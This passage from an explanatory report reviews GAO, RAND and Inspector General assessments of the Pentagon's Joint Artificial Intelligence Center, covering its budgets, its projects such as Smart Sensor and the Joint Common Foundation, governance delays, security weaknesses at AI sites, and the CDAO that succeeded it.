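| Money | $4.009 million saved by handing over two maintenance products | Savings for the units that received them |
| Realism and fidelity | None | Test scores for any product |
| Transition to users | 100 users and seven projects on the shared platform in July 2021 | How many projects reached regular military use |
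| Governance | Deadline of March 2020, missed | Evidence that rules changed practice |
| Department-wide adoption | A 2021 survey on collaboration | An earlier survey to compare it with |

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, issued two reports in early 2022 with the main title *Artificial Intelligence*. The February report covers weapon systems, and the March report covers strategy, record-keeping and collaboration. The JAIC was then still developing indicators of its own performance. It expected to report the first numbers by December 2021, two months before the CDAO took control, but neither report contains any.

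The March report also gives the center's total budget as $89 million in FY2019, $242.5 million in FY2020 and $278.2 million in FY2021. The FY2019 figure fills a gap in the Defense Information Systems Agency's budget books. The FY2021 figure is above the $200 million to $250 million a year that those books suggest, which makes the reported request of $290 million for that year more plausible.

The three budgets total $609.7 million. The February report says the center invested "approximately $610 million" over the same years in efforts that partly address the department's problems with AI. That figure therefore appears to be the center's whole budget, including support costs, rather than the cost of the tools the report describes.

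### What three projects delivered

The H-60 engine model is the clearest case of a product reaching users, because the department handed it to Army units. But the budget exhibit lists only what the JAIC saved by no longer paying for the model and a second product. Judging the model's benefit would require Army records of unplanned engine repairs before and after the handover, preferably compared with those of similar units without the model.

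The JAIC committed much more money to Smart Sensor, a prototype that processes video on board a drone, picks out threats and immediately sends that footage to analysts. A JAIC official told GAO that the commitment was roughly $50 million in FY2021, or 18 percent of that year's budget. GAO described the prototype as still in development in February 2022 and gave no accuracy figures.

The third project, the Joint Common Foundation, was supposed to save military offices from each building their own AI platform. The center began work on it in 2019 and opened an unclassified version in March 2021 to anyone with a standard department identity card. Four months later it had 100 users and seven projects. The data analytics platform Advana had at least 20,000 staff using it by October 2021. Advana had more potential users, because far more people look up data than build AI, but the Joint Common Foundation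 was still far from department-wide use.

Officials blamed the platform's delays on COVID-19 and on budget and contracting problems, including the cancellation of a large cloud contract. They had no date for full operation, and a plan with milestones that they had promised by August 2021 was still unfinished in November. There was some demand for the platform, since 12 of the 39 organizations in GAO's survey named it among their most important joint activities with the JAIC.

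Officials said in January 2023 that they had merged the platform's key parts into Advana, and in September 2025 the CDAO confirmed that the department no longer supported the platform. GAO still marked its recommendation for a plan as "implemented" because the department had produced a roadmap and adopted alternatives, so that status is not evidence that the platform succeeded. Some of the work may survive in Advana, but without a separate figure for the platform's cost, nobody can calculate how much of the money was wasted.

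### Large responsibilities, little authority

In December 2018 the JAIC's director asked the RAND Corporation, a nonprofit research organization, for an independent assessment of the Defense Department's position in AI. Congress had ordered a study of this kind in the defense policy law for FY2019. RAND published the results a year later in *The Department of Defense Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2019), which drew partly on interviews with officials.

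Reviewers found that the department's AI strategy lacked clear goals and metrics, and that the center lacked the authority, resources and visibility to be the focal point for AI, Inside Defense reported. The mismatch between the center's duties and its powers made it "exceedingly difficult for the JAIC to succeed", according to a passage quoted in Breaking Defense (2019). RAND's summary, *The Department of Defense's Posture for Artificial Intelligence* (Tarraf, Shelton and colleagues, 2021), recommends a five-year plan for the center with metrics and baseline measurements, and a review of all the department's AI investments once or twice a year.

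Dana Deasy, the Chief Information Officer, called the study "a thorough and thoughtful critique" and said the department would use it to plan its next steps, MeriTalk reported. The center had commissioned the study and stood to gain from a finding that it needed more power, but the researchers also criticized the lack of metrics, for which the center was partly responsible.

Congress raised the center's rank and gave it contracting powers about a year later, but planning improved more slowly. In its March 2022 report, GAO checked nine AI-related strategies and plans from the department and the military services against the standard elements of a complete strategy. None fully described the resources and investments it needed, and four left them out. Only one fully covered activities, milestones and performance measures. The department accepted all seven of GAO's recommendations but said the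 CDAO would decide how to carry them out once it was fully operational.

### The missed governance deadline

On 2 October 2019 the Deputy Secretary of Defense named the JAIC's director the senior official for coordinating AI. He gave the director until 30 March 2020 to produce a formal AI policy, a division of responsibilities and a governance structure. The center missed the deadline, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of Governance and Protection of Department of Defense Artificial Intelligence Data and Technology* (2020). The public version of the audit blacks out the new target date. GAO later listed a governance plan dated May 2020, so the delay may have been only about two months.

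The Inspector General, the department's internal watchdog, carried out the audit between April 2019 and March 2020 through interviews, document reviews and site visits. The auditors named six things the center's framework should include:

- a standard definition of AI
- a guide to which AI information is secret
- a reliable count of projects
- a way to share data
- legal and privacy standards
- a strategy for collaboration on similar projects

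The definition of AI matters most for judging spending. At the Air Force Research Laboratory, a technical manager counted a missile project as AI, while the project's own manager did not. Whether the project's money was included in a total for AI spending could therefore depend on who was asked.

RAND had concluded that a standard definition would not help the department identify its AI investments, because the technology changes too fast. The Inspector General disagreed and had the better argument, because even an imperfect definition would let Congress compare totals from year to year if everyone used it.

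Deasy, replying for the center, accepted four of the seven recommendations on governance and partly accepted the other three. He objected that the audit did not completely reflect the center's recent work, including a plan for a senior steering group and nine subcommittees. He also said the steering group had already agreed to use the definition in the department's 2018 AI strategy. The auditors answered that nobody had told the military services and agencies about this decision.

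Officials told GAO in July 2021 that they had closed or resolved the governance recommendations, including one on the definition of AI. But in GAO's survey that year, only 24 percent of respondents said they used the strategy's definition, while 50 percent used a different one from a recent law.

### Security failings outside the center

In the second half of the audit, the auditors checked security at six AI projects run by the four military services and by contractors for two defense agencies. The JAIC ran none of these sites, so the findings are not about the JAIC itself.

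All six had security weaknesses. Three did not consistently require strong passwords or a second proof of identity, and three did not properly monitor what users were doing. One contractor did not scan its network for vulnerabilities. At a Marine Corps site, the auditors found the master key to the server room lying on a desk.

An Army command disputed the findings, saying that its project was not yet handling classified or sensitive data and that many of the protections were therefore not yet required. The Navy denied breaking the rules on physical security. The Inspector General replied that both projects could handle sensitive data later. Six projects out of 446 are too few to show how common such failings were, but reviewers found problems at every site, which suggests that the failings were not isolated.

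The center itself had not produced a guide to secret information. An Army engineer called this the biggest governance problem on his project, because he could not tell when public data became military data that needed protection. Deasy said the center was writing a guide, but only for data that it produced or changed. The auditors rejected this as too narrow, because the law called for guidance on all the department's AI work.

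### An inventory without a total cost

The department produced several counts of its AI projects, and they do not form a trend.

| Count | Projects | Who counted |
|---|---|---|
| FY2018 | 511 | The JAIC's director, in Senate testimony |
| April 2018 | 456 | The Pentagon's cost assessment office |
| April 2019 | 446 | The Inspector General |
| April 2021 | 685 | The JAIC |

The cost office's list included projects that had ended, and the JAIC used a new method based on budget documents, so the rise to 685 doesn't mean that AI work grew by half in two years. The JAIC's inventory left out classified work and anything paid for with operating money, including the center's own running costs.

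Congress had asked for each program's funding, but the inventory gave no total. An official explained that AI is usually one part of a larger program and that budget documents do not list its cost separately. The center planned to fix this in a second phase. GAO found that the schedule for that work was incomplete and stopped at December 2021.

Without such a list, the center could not reliably find overlapping projects, and finding them was one of the main ways it was supposed to save money. The Inspector General gave the example of the Marine Corps and the Army, which both used data analysis to help prevent suicide and could have shared one tool. The JAIC had also listed suicide prevention among its planned health projects.

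### Too little time, or too many projects?

Some of these faults were the center's own, while others came from the department around it.

| Fault | Main responsibility | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| No targets or results for the JAIC's own projects | JAIC | It needed no one else's permission to measure them |
| Late plan for the Joint Common Foundation | Mostly JAIC | It ran the platform, though the cloud contract was outside its control |
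| Late governance framework | Shared | The center had the task from 2018 but formal authority only from October 2019 |
| Incomplete inventory | Shared | The center compiled it from budgets that do not separate AI |
| Weak security at AI sites | Department | The services and agencies ran the sites or supervised the contractors |
| Strategies without costs | Department | Several offices, the Army, the Navy, the Air Force and the Marine Corps wrote them |

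The best defense of the center's two main directors, General Shanahan and General Groen, is that the center received its powers late and one at a time. It gained formal authority to coordinate in October 2019, began reporting directly to the Deputy Secretary in January 2021, and gained contracting powers in August 2021 and broad rights to use the department's data in September 2021. It had all of these for less than five months before the CDAO took over.

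The center began with 27 positions, filled by people on loan for up to six months. Its deputy director told the auditors that the constant turnover would make it hard to do the job.

Under General Groen, the center described its work as adopting AI, then integrating it, then scaling it up. On this view, the early projects were a way to learn, and testing for department-wide results in 2021 was premature. GAO partly agreed, writing in February 2022 that it was "too soon to assess" how effective the department's efforts were, because most had only just started or were due within two years.

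The case against the center is that it took on too much for its size. By 2021 it had six mission initiatives, a cloud platform, a testing program, a training strategy, a new marketplace for AI contracts and the inventory. Officials told the Inspector General that they had concentrated on hiring, mission initiatives and ethical principles instead of the governance framework. In November 2020, a month after Groen took over, the center said it would move from small demonstrations toward helping other offices. The change suggests its leaders also saw limits to running so many projects themselves.

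Officials surveyed reported 101 working relationships with the JAIC and rated 49 percent of them in the lower half of a four-point scale for the extent of collaboration. These results fit both accounts, since a center would struggle to get others to work with it if it lacked authority or if it had taken on more work than its resources allowed.

The directors' defense explains the slow spread of AI across the department better than it explains the lack of performance measures. The center could not order the Army to use its platform, but it could have recorded whether its own products worked. The critics' case is stronger on staff time than on money, because the center put 18 percent of one year's budget into Smart Sensor rather than spreading its funds evenly over small projects.

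### The same problems under the CDAO

The CDAO is a partial test of these explanations because it reported to the Deputy Secretary from the start and combined four offices. If it had the same problems as the JAIC, the JAIC's size and rank were probably not the only causes.

The Deputy Secretary had ordered a charter for the CDAO by 1 June 2022, but it was still a draft two years later, according to the DoD Inspector General's evaluation of the CDAO (2024). The evaluators also found more than 60 directives and other official documents that still assigned duties to the JAIC or the other three former offices. Draft policies dealt with only six of those documents. The CDAO and the Chief Information Officer also disagreed about who was responsible for "digital infrastructure".

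The CDAO neither accepted nor rejected the recommendations. It said it was already following written guidance for its strategy, but conceded that the evaluators had made "a credible claim" that the department might not be getting the full benefits of AI. It was also working with the Chief Information Officer on a database of AI spending, so the department still lacked a reliable total more than five years after creating the JAIC.

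In 2023 GAO reported that the Defense Department had no department-wide guidance on buying AI. According to MeriTalk, GAO also found that the department had not fully defined or identified its AI workforce.

The comparison is limited because some of the CDAO's problems may have been new, arising from the confusion that merging four offices created. The Inspector General had planned to examine how the CDAO bought and developed AI products, but dropped this to concentrate on strategy and policy, so the evaluation offers no evidence on whether the tools the JAIC had paid for worked.

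The department later fixed some of the problems, and by September 2025 GAO had closed six of its seven recommendations from March 2022, including those on common terms, performance indicators and a plan for the inventory. The remaining recommendation is that the department define who is responsible for what when its organizations work together on AI. The CDAO did not issue its charter until November 2024, and in August 2025 the department moved the office and ordered a revision of the charter.
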